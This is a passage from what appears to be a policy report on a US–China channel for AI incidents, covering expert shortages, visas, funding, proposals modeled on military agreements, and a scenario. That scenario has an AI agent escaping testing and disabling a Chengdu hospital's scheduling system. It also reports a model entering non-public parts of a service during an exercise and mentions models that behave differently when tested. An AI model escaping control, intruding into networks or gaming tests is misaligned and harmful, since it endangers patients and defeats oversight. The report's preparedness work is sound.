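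Asia Society's argument that weak bureaucracies are the more immediate constraint applies better to carrying out agreements than to announcing them. Biden and Xi needed no new institution to affirm human control of nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi could also announce an incident channel without one, but they would need one to operate it. Someone has to answer calls on the channel, and EconoTimes found in mid-November that neither government had said who would. The gap between expertise and authority may explain the delay.

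The progress of the trade talks casts some doubt on this. The Board of Trade, a body for negotiating lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods from each side, came out of the same summits and group of officials as the AI dialogue. It first met by video on November 13, and China's Commerce Ministry announced the date and said a working group on agriculture would soon meet, Ng reported. The governments published nothing comparable about AI. They seem to have put more effort into trade, which they cared about more.

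But both countries also have large trade ministries, with people who have negotiated tariffs for decades and know their counterparts. A trade official can get a list of farm products from colleagues, but no office in either government has a ready list of AI incidents serious enough to justify calling the other country's officials at night. Trade talks may have moved faster because the leaders wanted them more, because they had the staff for them, or both.

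Some of the unfinished work on the incident channel would help to distinguish between these explanations. Deciding which incidents are serious enough to report requires people who understand the models, so a lack of capacity could easily delay it. Naming the office responsible on each side takes almost no expertise, so if the two governments have still not done so privately, the more likely reason is that neither leader has told anyone to. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could agree in a few minutes to name the offices.

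## Training people who know AI, security and the other country

The people who run the incident channel will need years of training. Few people in either country understand both AI and military or nuclear strategy and also know the other country's language and politics. Most of the flow of American students to China has also stopped. China has far more people who have lived in the other country, but it is hard to tell how many of them understand both AI and weapons.

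### Why three requirements leave so few people

Suppose that one in ten Americans who study in China learns Chinese well enough to work in it, one in ten of those also trains in AI, and one in ten of that group goes on to study military or nuclear strategy. These fractions are guesses, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. The numbers of Americans studying in China come from Open Doors' *Country and Area Facts and Figures 2025* (2026), part of an annual survey by the Institute of International Education, and cover those who received academic credit for their study there.

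| | 2018/19 | 2023/24 |
|---|---|---|
| Americans studying in China for credit | 11,639 | 1,749 |
| Learn Chinese well enough to work in it | 1,164 | 175 |
| Also train in AI | 116 | 17 |
| Also study military or nuclear strategy | 12 | 2 |

If each requirement removes nine-tenths of the people who are left, three requirements reduce the pool to a thousandth of its size. The result depends heavily on these guessed fractions. If one in five people met each requirement, the 2023/24 group would produce 14 people with all three kinds of knowledge. If only one in twenty did, it would take four or five groups of that size to produce one such person.

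The calculation also assumes that the three interests are unrelated, and they may not be. Students who want to work at the Pentagon have a good reason to learn Chinese, while computer science students have little time for it. The State Department's language school allows diplomats 88 weeks of full-time classes to learn Mandarin. The calculation also leaves out Americans who grew up speaking Chinese or learned it in Taiwan. But whatever the fractions are, if they stay the same while the number of students falls by 85 percent, the number of people with all three kinds of knowledge falls by 85 percent too.

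The same estimate for China starts from a much larger pool. *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students* (Childs, 2026) counts 114,043 Chinese graduate students at American universities in 2025/26. Huxiu reports that about 23 percent of all Chinese students in the United States study mathematics or computing. If the same share holds for graduate students, about 26,600 are in those fields. If a third of them finish each year and half of those go home, China would gain about 4,400 people a year with technical training and experience of American life. Even if only one in a thousand took up strategy, a hundredth of the fraction assumed for Americans, China would gain four people a year with all three kinds of knowledge, compared with two for the United States.

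A delegation can combine an AI engineer, a nuclear strategist and a China specialist rather than fill every seat with someone who knows all three subjects, as long as its members can explain things to one another quickly. If a Chinese official proposed keeping AI out of nuclear "decision-making", the engineer could judge whether software that ranks a commander's options falls under the ban. The strategist would know where the software sits in the chain of command, and the China specialist might know whether the official had the authority to make the proposal. But if nobody on the team knew two of the subjects, the three could easily misunderstand one another without noticing. Training more people in two fields may therefore be more realistic than finding people who have mastered three.

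### Americans who know China

The number of Americans studying in China peaked at nearly 15,000 in 2011/12, according to The PIE News' *US to face "critical shortage" of expertise on China* (2026). It had already fallen before the pandemic and has hardly recovered since.

| Academic year | Chinese students in the United States | Americans studying in China for credit |
|---|---|---|
| 2017/18 | 363,341 | 11,613 |
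| 2019/20 | 372,532 | 2,481 |
| 2021/22 | 290,086 | 211 |
| 2023/24 | 277,398 | 1,749 |

The two columns measure different things, as *Should young Americans study in China?* (Ng, 2026) points out. Most Chinese students go to the United States for a whole degree, and their total includes graduates who have stayed on to work temporarily. Americans have traditionally gone to China for language classes or a short exchange. The table is therefore more useful for seeing how each flow has changed than for comparing their sizes.

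Other counts of Americans in China are similarly low. Camp's *Where Will the Next Generation of China Hands Come From?* reports that Nicholas Burns's staff contacted Chinese universities before he left as US ambassador in January 2025 and found 1,104 American students. China had 380,000 international students in 2024/25, according to China.org.cn's *China attracts 380,000 international students in 2024-2025* (2026), so Americans probably made up less than one percent of them.

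China's government is trying to attract more young Americans. During his visit to Washington in September 2026, Xi invited 100,000 to come for study and exchanges over the next five years. He had set a target of 50,000 in 2023, and Xinhua says China reached it early. Most of the trips China has arranged under the earlier initiative last one to three weeks, according to *America's China Talent Challenge* (2026), the report of a working group convened by the US-China Education Trust (USCET), a Washington nonprofit. These short stays explain the apparent conflict with the Open Doors figures. Such a trip may make a high school student want to learn Chinese, but three weeks is too short to learn to read a Chinese military journal.

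Fewer Americans are studying Chinese in the United States, too. The Modern Language Association's census found about 46,000 enrollments in Chinese courses at American colleges in fall 2021, down from about 61,000 in 2013. The decline began before the pandemic, so closed borders cannot be the only cause.

AI translation makes part of this loss less serious. An American who cannot read Chinese can now get the gist of almost any article. But judging whether an article reflects official policy takes knowledge of the people and institutions behind it.

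David Lampton, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins University who chaired the USCET group, first went to China in October 1976. *Fewer US students are studying in China* (2026) reports that he says he gained empathy there, meaning a sense of how people will react rather than sympathy with them. Diplomats handling an AI incident would similarly need to judge how Chinese officials would react. But a semester in Beijing teaches students very little about how the PLA makes decisions, and they would have to learn that later.

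USCET expects a critical shortage of specialists with experience in China within a decade, as the current ones retire. The group that made this forecast has a stake in the subject, since several members built their careers on exchanges with China and the US Embassy in Beijing paid for the work. But the group also included a former CIA official and a former State Department coordinator for China, who know what the government needs from such specialists. USCET's report covers only the social sciences and humanities, so it does not show how many American engineers know China.

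### Lost programs and new fellowships

The US government once paid for many American specialists to go to China. Derk Bodde, the first American scholar in the Fulbright exchange program, arrived in 1948 and recorded the end of the Chinese civil war. In July 2020, President Trump ended Fulbright exchanges with China by executive order. The Peace Corps, which sent volunteers to teach English, has also left China, and two State Department language programs no longer operate in the mainland.

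The most direct loss for security work may be the Boren Awards, which have also stopped funding study in mainland China. The awards pay for students to learn languages that matter to national security, and recipients must then work for the federal government for a time. Students can sometimes get money from Chinese sources instead, but according to USCET many are reluctant to take it. Anyone who hopes for a security clearance has reason to refuse it.

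Funding for language and area studies at American universities has also become less reliable. The federal government has supported university centers and student fellowships in these fields since 1958, now under a law known as Title VI. In September 2025, the Education Department cut off that year's grants for both. Unlike the suspension of Fulbright exchanges, this affected students who never planned to leave the United States.

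The United States has meanwhile become better at bringing technical people into government. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973, and TechCongress has placed technologists there since 2016. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, sends people who know about AI and other emerging technologies to congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

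These fellowships help narrow the gap between expertise and authority, because an official who needs to understand a model can ask a fellow who works nearby. They teach fellows little about China. None of them requires Chinese, and a fellow may spend a year working on AI bills without meeting a Chinese expert. As a result, few Americans gain experience in both Beijing and an AI laboratory. Many fellows also leave government when the fellowship ends.

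### China's larger supply

Many Chinese students still go to the United States, although the total has fallen for six years in a row, to 254,458 in 2025/26. Undergraduates account for most of the decline. Their number fell by almost half in six years, to about 75,000, while the number of graduate students fell by about 17 percent, according to Huxiu's *赴美留学人数跌至6年来最低，美国科学界担忧不已* (2026). The smaller decline among graduate students matters more for AI because they work in research laboratories.

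Many of these students return. In 2025, about 570,600 Chinese left to study abroad and 535,600 came home, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Overseas Student Numbers Drop to a Decade Low* (2026). Of the eight million who have finished their studies abroad since 1978, 87 percent have gone back. These figures cover all countries and subjects, and the rate for AI researchers trained in the United States may be much lower.

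China has also made it easier to study security at university. In December 2020, the authorities that approve degrees made national security studies a first-level discipline, which lets universities seek approval for master's and doctoral programs in it. Area studies received the same status in 2022. Students can now write a thesis on the American military in a field designed for such work, where they once had to fit it into political science or history.

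The new degrees won't necessarily produce people who can discuss AI with Americans. Xi's idea of national security covers political stability, the economy, culture and technology as well as military threats. A national security graduate may have spent years studying how the party prevents unrest and know little about nuclear weapons. Area studies covers the whole world, and many students will choose Africa or Southeast Asia over the United States.

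Arms control has a longer history as a university subject. Li Bin, the former weapons scientist who complained about the neglect of AI in the nuclear talks, founded Tsinghua's arms control program. Tsinghua also has one of China's best computer science departments, an institute for the international governance of AI under Xue Lan, and CISS. A student there could in principle learn about models, weapons and the United States on one campus. But the published lists of CISS participants include very few technical researchers, so sharing a campus with engineers has not been enough to bring them into the dialogue.

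American studies is an established field in China. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences opened an institute for it in 1981, and Fudan University started its own center a few years later. English is a standard subject in Chinese schools, so a Chinese engineer can usually read American research without special training, while very few American engineers can read Chinese. The United States is also more open about its policy, which makes it easier to study from a distance.

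That advantage could shrink as fewer Chinese undergraduates go to the United States, because the next generation of specialists may have to rely more on documents and less on experience. A Chinese scholar who has never worked in Washington may read every strategy document and still misjudge how much power a congressional committee has. Chinese specialists have already tended to overestimate American military AI.

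### Visas and the question of who is dangerous

American visa rules are strictest for the people a security dialogue needs. Presidential Proclamation 10043, issued in 2020, restricts student and exchange visas for Chinese citizens seeking to do graduate study or research if they have studied or worked at institutions that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian technology for military purposes. Huxiu reports that the United States has refused visas to applicants from Beihang University, the Harbin Institute of Technology and Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. Beihang and Harbin do a lot of defense research, so their graduates are among the Chinese most likely to understand both AI and weapons.

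The American reason for the rule is understandable, since an engineer who learns to build better drones in California might go home and build them for the PLA. The House Select Committee on China's *From PhD to PLA* warns that without closer screening, the United States "risks training the next generation of engineers, scientists, and weapons designers" for China's military. Someone who learns how American laboratories test AI could use the knowledge to prevent accidents or to design weapons, and a visa officer can't know in advance which.

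But the rule treats a five-year doctorate and a three-day conference as similar risks if both require an exchange visa. A doctoral student may work with unpublished research for years, while a conference guest hears what the hosts choose to share. Officials could assess conference visits separately and remain cautious about doctoral students.

Between May and August 2025, the United States issued Chinese applicants 40,034 F-1 visas, the main type for students, down from 61,075 in the same months of 2024, according to Caixin. In July 2026 the Trump administration issued a rule that would limit students' stays to four years, but a federal court blocked it in September, the Chinese news portal Ifeng reported. Many doctorates take longer than four years. In October the administration proposed charging universities $70,000 when a foreign student first applies to work in the United States after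 graduating.

Officials in Beijing see this as discrimination. *Will fewer Chinese students make the US 'safer'?* (2026), a *Global Times* editorial carried by People's Daily Online, accused Washington of having "politicized and weaponized" normal exchanges. In December, a People's Daily article pointed out that American universities were losing money. Neither piece addressed the complaint that China refuses visas too.

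China turns away some American scholars because of the subjects they study, according to USCET. China has also imposed exit bans on a small number of Americans, preventing them from leaving the country. Incidents involving students and scholars are extremely rare, but families and university lawyers may worry about even a small chance of detention. Neysun Mahboubi, who directs a project on US–China relations at the University of Pennsylvania, said officials from both countries often reply that such cases are a tiny percentage of the total. He thinks they fail to see how nervous people already are.

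Scholars who get a visa may still lack access to information. Lampton traces new barriers to archives and fieldwork to the start of Xi's rule, before Trump's trade war, and says Americans feel the relationship is unequal. Sun Chenghao of CISS puts more blame on the tariffs that followed Trump's inauguration in 2017. The barriers matter especially for security research, because a scholar in Beijing who can't visit archives or interview officials learns little more than they could in a good library.

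Chinese scholars at state universities and institutes usually need their employers' permission to travel abroad, so an American visa may not be enough. Official warnings about spies have made some Chinese institutions less willing to host Americans, and Zhao found that nuclear experts have become reluctant to share even public information with foreigners.

### The fear of losing a clearance

American students have another reason to avoid China. Many government security jobs require a clearance, and students worry that investigators will hold time in China against them. Amy Gadsden, a former State Department adviser who now runs China programs at the University of Pennsylvania, said students ask her about this "all the time".

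Their fear has some basis. By 2019 the FBI had questioned at least five Americans who had studied at Yenching Academy, a master's program at Peking University, to find out whether Chinese intelligence had recruited them, according to ChinaFile's *Why Is the FBI Investigating Americans Who Study in China?* (2019). Chinese agents have approached American students and recruited a few of them. An FBI interview does not mean that someone will lose a clearance, but students who hear about such interviews may not want to take the risk.

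Rosie Levine, the executive director of USCET, told The PIE News there was no "clear evidence" that experience in China hurts an applicant's chances. Agencies complain that they cannot find enough people who have it. By November 2026 the FBI was trying to counter the fear that travel to China hurts students' careers, according to The Star's *Will China travel hurt US students' careers?* (2026).

Besides risking refusal, someone who has lived in China may wait longer for an answer, and a graduate who needs an income may take another job in the meantime. The government could measure how much living in China hurts an application by comparing refusal rates and waiting times for applicants who have lived there with those for similar applicants who have not. Without such figures, a cautious student might reasonably choose Taiwan instead. Open Doors reported a record number of Americans studying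 in Taiwan in 2024/25.

Taiwan is a good place to learn Mandarin, and its experts know a great deal about the PLA. But an American who has studied only there will have fewer personal contacts in Beijing. In a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese officials may also trust that person less as an intermediary.

### Universities pull back

Restrictions on research links began with worries about technology but now affect other subjects too. In September 2024, the House committee on China published the report *CCP on the Quad*, which accused the Communist Party of using university partnerships to train its people in fields such as AI and semiconductors. Within a month, the Georgia Institute of Technology moved to end its partnerships in China.

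State legislatures have added their own rules. A Florida law restricted university partnerships with China and six other countries, and left universities unsure whether they could make offers to Chinese graduate students, according to ChinaFile's *New Security Measures Curtailing the Study of China Alarm Educators* (2024). In some states, public universities have canceled study trips and stopped ordering books and data from China, USCET found. Refusing to order Chinese books does nothing to keep American technology from reaching China, and it makes China harder to study.

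Brookings' *Does scientific collaboration with China make America stronger or more vulnerable?* includes arguments for both more and less openness in research. For a security dialogue, the same rule need not apply to every subject. A university could keep Chinese visitors out of a laboratory that designs military sensors and still let its political scientists interview retired officers in Beijing.

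The two governments consult on trade, finance, military communications and the drug trade, but they have no regular forum for discussing education. A university whose scholar cannot get a visa usually has to solve the problem alone.

### Who pays for a career

Foundations used to pay for much of the nuclear work done outside the American government. The largest donor, the MacArthur Foundation, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field, then wound down its grants over the next few years. Other donors, including the Carnegie Corporation, stayed, but organizations that had relied on MacArthur had to find new money or do less.

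Around the same time, new money arrived for AI. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025) gave $55 million to start CSET and later supported the Horizon fellowships. A young researcher who once might have sought a nuclear grant now has good reason to study AI instead. If nuclear specialists move into AI policy, more people could know both subjects. But newcomers to AI policy have little reason to spend years learning about nuclear forces, so fewer people may end up understanding them in detail.

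Depending on a few donors creates problems even when money is plentiful. Critics of the AI fellowships have complained that a donor with strong views on AI risk can influence the offices where the fellows work. Donors can also change their priorities faster than researchers can change careers. The unofficial dialogue on AI also depends on a few private funders.

When a grant ends, the people it funded disperse, although their reports usually stay online. An analyst who has spent three years learning which PLA institutes matter may move to a consulting firm or an AI company. The next project then has to pay someone else to learn the same things, and Chinese colleagues have to get to know a new person. Little remained of the nuclear dialogues after their only sponsor withdrew. Chen (2026) names the lack of career paths and political friction as reasons the United States is running short of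 China specialists in *Fewer opportunities, less passion, no clue?*. Scholarships to study in Beijing do not help much if students cannot find relevant jobs when they return.

In China, the state pays for most of these careers. Universities and institutes employ the experts, and ministries commission research from them. Fudan University's institute of international studies, for example, is a key partner for the Foreign Ministry's policy research from 2025 to 2027. Chinese experts are therefore less likely to lose their careers because a foundation stops funding their work, but they have less freedom to study subjects the government would rather avoid. They may also have no other source of support if they lose official approval, whereas an American center that loses a donor can look for another.

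### The scarcest knowledge on each side

Of knowledge of AI, security and China, the scarcest in the United States is probably first-hand knowledge of today's China. The evidence that it has declined sharply is strong, because Open Doors and the embassy's count agree on the scale and many of the programs that paid for long stays are still closed. Whether it is scarcer than knowledge of AI or nuclear strategy is less certain, because no survey counts all three in the same group of people. The shortage of China specialists on the American team in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is consistent with the claim. People with both technical training and long experience in China are probably even rarer.

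China has plenty of people who know English and the United States, and many who know AI. Its main shortage seems to be of AI specialists who have also studied military strategy and are free to discuss it with foreigners. This is much less certain, because the Chinese student figures do not show who went into security work, and the PLA may employ many people with both kinds of expertise whom outsiders never meet. If it does, China already has the knowledge but is keeping it out of the dialogue, and new degree programs would not change that.

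## Proposals for filling the gaps

Because specialists take years to train and the incident channel may be needed much sooner, most current proposals try to make better use of people who already work on AI, by giving them regular meetings, counterpart offices or a procedure to follow. Few of these proposals would cost much. It is less clear whether anyone would use the arrangements in a crisis, though the two countries' armed forces have nearly three decades of experience with a similar one.

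### A standing dialogue on risks and incidents

The broadest plan for handling incidents is the AI Risk and Incident Dialogue (AIRID), which Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren of IAPS proposed in September 2026, shortly before the two governments met in New York. Godek and Elmgren give it four functions:

- developing shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents
- routinely exchanging information about risks, incidents and each country's own rules
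- setting up procedures for notifying each other of incidents
- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened

The incident channel that Trump and Xi approved later that month is a first step toward notification, but it would be hard to use without the other measures. Without an agreed definition of an incident, a duty officer has to guess whether to call. The officer who takes the call needs to know how AI agents normally behave to see why the reported behavior is alarming. If nobody reviews the incident afterwards, each government keeps its own version of events and has less reason to believe the next warning.

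Appointed representatives would lead a coordinating group, as they did in the US-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue under Obama. Bessent and He Lifeng could fill those posts now. Subgroups would do the detailed work and include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry, who were largely missing from earlier talks. Drones and other physical military systems would stay with existing defense channels. The governments have already agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

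Godek and Elmgren want to introduce the dialogue in phases, which makes sense because some parts could start much sooner than others. The governments could exchange duty officers' names and telephone numbers in a day. Agreeing on definitions takes far longer. The five nuclear powers needed ten years for their glossary, and the Brookings and Tsinghua teams published separate lists. Requiring agreed definitions first might delay notification for years, so officials could meanwhile work from a short list of examples, such as an AI agent that gets into the computer systems of a hospital or power station in the other country.

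An earlier proposal, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024), would go further. It is modeled on the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 and their 1971 agreement to tell each other about nuclear accidents and planned missile launches. An AI version could require notice of major training runs and new AI-enabled weapons. Such notices would reveal what each country was about to build, so they would be much harder to agree on than reports of accidents.

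### The military agreement behind the plan

AIRID borrows its format from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA). The U.S. Department of Defense and China's Ministry of National Defense signed the MMCA in Beijing on January 19, 1998, to create a regular forum for discussing how their ships and aircraft behave near each other. Its preamble refers to the experience shared by "professional mariners and airmen". Chinese and American pilots face the same dangers when they fly close together, whatever their governments think about who controls the sea below.

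A working group meets twice a year, and a larger plenary session is held once a year. At these meetings, officers review how well both sides have followed their agreed rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and discuss how to make encounters safer. In November 2024, officers from the US Indo-Pacific Command, the Pacific Fleet, the Pacific Air Forces and the Coast Guard met officers of the PLA's navy and air force in Qingdao, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024). A major general led the American delegation and a rear admiral led the Chinese one, the South China Morning Post reported.

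Beijing suspended the MMCA talks after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022. The two sides had last met in December 2021, by video, and did not meet again until April 2024. By then Biden and Xi had agreed to restore military contacts, according to AFP's *US, China resume talks on safe military interactions* (2024). Under Trump, they met in April and November 2025, Reuters reported, and in Hawaii in May 2026, according to The Standard's *Chinese US militaries hold candid talks on air and maritime safety*. The MMCA has outlasted several American presidents and a period of trade tension, but a dispute over Taiwan stopped it for about twenty months.

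The agreement's effect on safety is hard to measure. In the fall of 2023, while the meetings were suspended, the Pentagon accused Chinese pilots of making many risky approaches to American and allied aircraft, according to The Washington Times (2024). The lack of meetings may have made matters worse. But Stashwick, in *US and China Conclude Annual Military Safety Talks in Hawaii*, noted that unsafe incidents also persisted while the meetings were being held. Nghiên cứu Biển Đông, a Vietnamese website about the South China Sea, reports criticism that the agreement isn't binding and that either side can cancel talks for political reasons.

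The Carnegie Endowment (2023) points out that consultations may prevent accidental escalation but can do little about escalation that a government intends. A pilot ordered to fly dangerously close, for example, already knows the rules. This limit matters less for a runaway AI agent, because both governments would presumably want to stop it.

In other ways, though, the MMCA is an imperfect model for AI. It provides for periodic reviews rather than emergency calls, so it offers no tested procedure for an urgent warning. The officers who attend represent the forces whose conduct they discuss, while AI officials would often be discussing software that private companies build and run. Both militaries also know when two aircraft have nearly collided and who was involved, but they may not know that an AI agent has broken into a network or whose agent it was.

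### Matching offices and technical bodies

Karson Elmgren has also addressed the narrower question of who should send and receive a warning. After the Beijing summit in May, Elmgren and Clarissa Koh suggested in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that the State Department run the American end of the channel with help from CAISI. China's Foreign Ministry could run the Chinese end with the internet regulator, or the regulator could lead. Diplomats would pass on the message, and technical staff would explain it.

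Their model is the State Department's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges arms control notices with other governments. A State Department official directs it and a military officer is usually the deputy. In an AI version, the deputy could come from CAISI. Sun Xiaobo is a suitable diplomat on the Chinese side. He heads the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, coordinates the ministry's work on AI and has co-chaired a dialogue on AI with Britain.

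The governments have since put Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng in charge of the dialogue. This doesn't necessarily rule out the proposal, since they could set policy while other offices handled messages. But the staff would need funding. Keeping one person at a desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, so each country would need at least five people, plus engineers on call.

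Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies to run the channel because political disputes may disrupt military contacts more easily than civilian ones. The suspension of the MMCA supports this concern. However, the trade talks that now host the AI dialogue are civilian and have their own political risks.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that the testing bodies start with how to test models for extreme risks. It reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the results of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's own tests as similar to his company's. If Beijing named the laboratory as CAISI's counterpart, the two could begin by comparing how they design such tests.

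*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that each delegation pair senior officials with technical experts, and that the two sides exchange best practices without negotiating a treaty. This is probably the easiest of all the proposals to carry out, because a minister can add people to a delegation without creating a new office.

### Asia Society's layered scheme

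Asia Society expects the dialogue to develop several layers over at least one to two years. Testing bodies would exchange technical knowledge, while diplomatic and national security agencies would supervise them. The governments would also agree on limited confidence-building measures, beginning with AI-enabled cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. If all went well, they could move on to loss of control and self-improving AI systems.

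The scheme is meant to connect the experts who test models with the people who have the authority to act on the results. It also includes companies, because small teams inside the leading laboratories know the most about frontier models. The Frontier Model Forum could represent some of the American companies. Asia Society suggests watching whether Zeng Yi joins the Chinese delegation, as a sign of how seriously Beijing takes the technical work.

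Technical dialogue is less independent of political dialogue than it looks, because technical contacts between government bodies probably need at least tacit political protection. The exchange between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories was going well in 1998, but it collapsed once American politicians turned against it. Their experience suggests that if relations soured, AI testers could not keep talking after ministers had stopped.

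### Subjects for unofficial talks

Unofficial experts could prepare much of this, but they need to know what they can safely discuss. IAPS published a list of such topics in May 2024. It includes company practices such as risk assessments before release, each country's experience with regulation, possible red lines, and how an AI accident might unfold. It also includes more technical topics, such as how to keep AI systems safe when they interact. Engineers can explain how a company decides whether to release a model without revealing how the company built it.

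*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* identifies topics on which the two countries already have significant common ground. Tsinghua CISS published a proposal to organize the official talks around the three categories in the International AI Safety Report, which are misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions would be a good place to start, because a country can admit to one without admitting hostile intent.

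A poll in the newsletter ChinaTalk suggests that the agenda should be short. Veterans of official US–China dialogues and experts in unofficial talks on AI safety rated twelve possible subjects. Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the veterans expected less from official dialogue. They gave only two subjects, one of them nuclear risk, a better than even chance of productive official talks.

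At a Brookings event in October 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed discussing how to build test environments that AI models cannot escape, and how to test models that behave differently when they recognize a test. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested "selective sharing", in which the two sides start by exchanging limited information about incidents, some of it already public. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports both ideas. Officials could begin with the Hugging Face break-in, since much of the information about it is public and both countries have a reason to study it.

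### Exercises, training and likely costs

In an unofficial exercise, a weapon from one fictional country killed a pilot from another, and the players had to show that the death was an accident caused by an algorithm's mistake. They quickly realized that nobody would believe them when relations were so tense, an official told DefenseScoop (2024).

The people who will answer the incident channel could play through a similar case, joined by a company engineer and someone with the authority to release information. The real staff would need to take part because a scholar playing a duty officer cannot discover that the real officer lacks a secure telephone. Elmgren and Koh also want the two sides to exchange routine messages between emergencies, so that they already know each other when the first real warning comes.

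Training programs could supply some of the staff. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, runs an accelerator that teaches technical skills to mid-career national security professionals interested in AI and nuclear policy. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), also on the institute's website, argues that the two countries need a habit of talking. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* suggests that many people want to enter the field. They would still need to learn about China, perhaps by joining a Track 2 delegation as note-takers.

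The table gives rough estimates. Meeting costs are based on the about $230,000 that the Pentagon paid for each nuclear dialogue, not adjusted for inflation. AIRID's meeting costs cover a coordinating group and four subgroups that each meet twice a year.

| Proposal | Who would act | Likely American cost | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRID | Appointed representatives, agencies and companies | $2.3 million a year for meetings | Days for contacts, years for definitions |
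| Matching offices | State Department and CAISI; Foreign Ministry and internet regulator | At least five staff, plus engineers on call | Months after leaders assign the task |
| Layered scheme | Testing bodies, security agencies and diplomats | Unknown, mostly salaries | At least one to two years |
| Track 2 talks on chosen subjects | Research institutes and their donors | $460,000 a year for two rounds | From the next round |
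| Joint exercises | Channel staff, officials and companies | $230,000 each in person, less by video | Months |
| Training and fellowships | Nonprofits, universities and governments | Depends on the number of places | A year or two, longer for knowledge of China |

Even AIRID's meetings would cost only about a quarter of CAISI's $10 million allocation, so a lack of money is a poor explanation for failing to build the channel, though it may well explain a shortage of engineers to support it.

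### The first 72 hours of an incident

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent on a Friday evening. The agent escapes, gets into a hospital network in the Chinese city of Chengdu, and disables the system that schedules operations. Something similar has happened on a smaller scale. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. The company found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records.

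In the first 12 hours, the hospital's staff notice the failure and call the police, whose cyber units oversee network security. China's computer emergency response center traces the traffic to rented servers in a third country. At this stage, the investigators know they have an intruder, but they may not know that it is an AI agent or that an American company built it.

An AI company might be the first to notice an incident involving one of its agents, if someone is monitoring the agent's logs. It could shut the agent down and tell the Super Intelligence Force, which has asked AI companies to report incidents. But that body is temporary, and the White House has announced no permanent replacement. The Federation of American Scientists has urged Congress to create a lasting reporting system. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists the choices such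 a system would require, including who must report, which incidents count and what happens after a report.

China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Still, Elmgren and Koh consider domestic incident reporting underdeveloped in both countries. They favor building the channel anyway, because waiting for reporting systems to mature could take too long.

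**Hours 12 to 30 are for deciding whether the incident was an accident.** The company's engineers can see what they told the agent to do. CAISI could rerun the model under similar conditions to see whether it repeats the behavior. Only the intelligence agencies can say whether some part of the US government was secretly using the agent. Nobody has the job of combining these three answers into one finding.

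Chinese investigators have the hospital's records but not the company's. The Ministry of State Security would probably suspect an American intelligence operation, since its work includes looking for them. The Shanghai AI Laboratory might recognize the behavior of a malfunctioning AI agent, but no public procedure requires anyone to consult the lab.

Officials would also have to decide whether the break-in was serious enough to report. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as an event that endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". Postponed operations at one hospital might not qualify. If the agent reached ten hospitals, the break-in clearly would qualify, but by then the warning would be late. A lower threshold would produce earlier warnings but also more false alarms.

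In hours 30 to 36, someone has to authorize a message to Beijing. CAISI cannot speak for the United States. The company could telephone the hospital, but its lawyers might object, and Beijing would not treat the call as an official explanation. Bessent or the president could approve a message, but neither government has said publicly who may approve one if the senior officials are asleep, traveling or unwilling to decide.

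The message would have to be delivered between hours 36 and 48. The Defense Telephone Link, which connects the two militaries, requires 48 hours' notice for a call, according to Elmgren and Koh, so a call requested at hour 36 would begin at hour 84. Calls on the older Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. The American embassy could deliver a note, but the official who received it on a Sunday morning would need to find someone who understood it.

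A useful message could be short. It would include when the agent escaped, which servers it used, what it did in the network, how to block it and whether the company had stopped it.

Between hours 48 and 72, Chinese technicians could compare the times and server addresses in the message with the hospital's own records. If they matched, the hospital could remove the intruder with more confidence, and nobody in China would need access to the model. A match would not prove that the break-in was an accident, because a spy agency would also know what its own agent had done.

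Investigators could look for other clues, such as whether the agent had also entered networks of no interest to spies, or whether Washington had sent its warning before China complained. To learn more, they would need the company's instructions to the agent and perhaps the model itself. The company would probably refuse, and there is no neutral body that both countries would trust to examine the evidence.

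If an AI agent built on a Chinese model broke into a hospital in Ohio, the hospital could call CISA for help. But the model's developer might know very little about the attack, because many Chinese models are open-weight and a criminal in a third country could be running one. Chinese officials could honestly say that they did not know who was responsible, and US officials would have good reason to doubt them. The most useful Chinese official would be one who could demand records from AI and cloud companies and share the relevant parts with the United States.

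In this table, "none" means that neither government had publicly named a post or body for the task by December 5, 2026.

| Step | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a break-in at a domestic hospital | Hospital staff, CISA | Hospital staff, police cyber units, emergency response center |
| Receive a report from the agent's developer | Super Intelligence Force, until February 2027 | Internet regulator, but its role in incidents abroad is unclear |
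| Judge whether it was an accident | None; company, CAISI and intelligence agencies each know part | None; laboratories, regulator and security ministries each know part |
| Approve a notice to the other government | None below the leaders of the dialogue | None below the leaders of the dialogue |
| Receive the notice | None | None |
| Check the other side's account | None | None |

The posts for judging and checking would be the hardest to fill because they require people with technical knowledge, access to secrets and permission to share some of what they find.

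### Objections and replies

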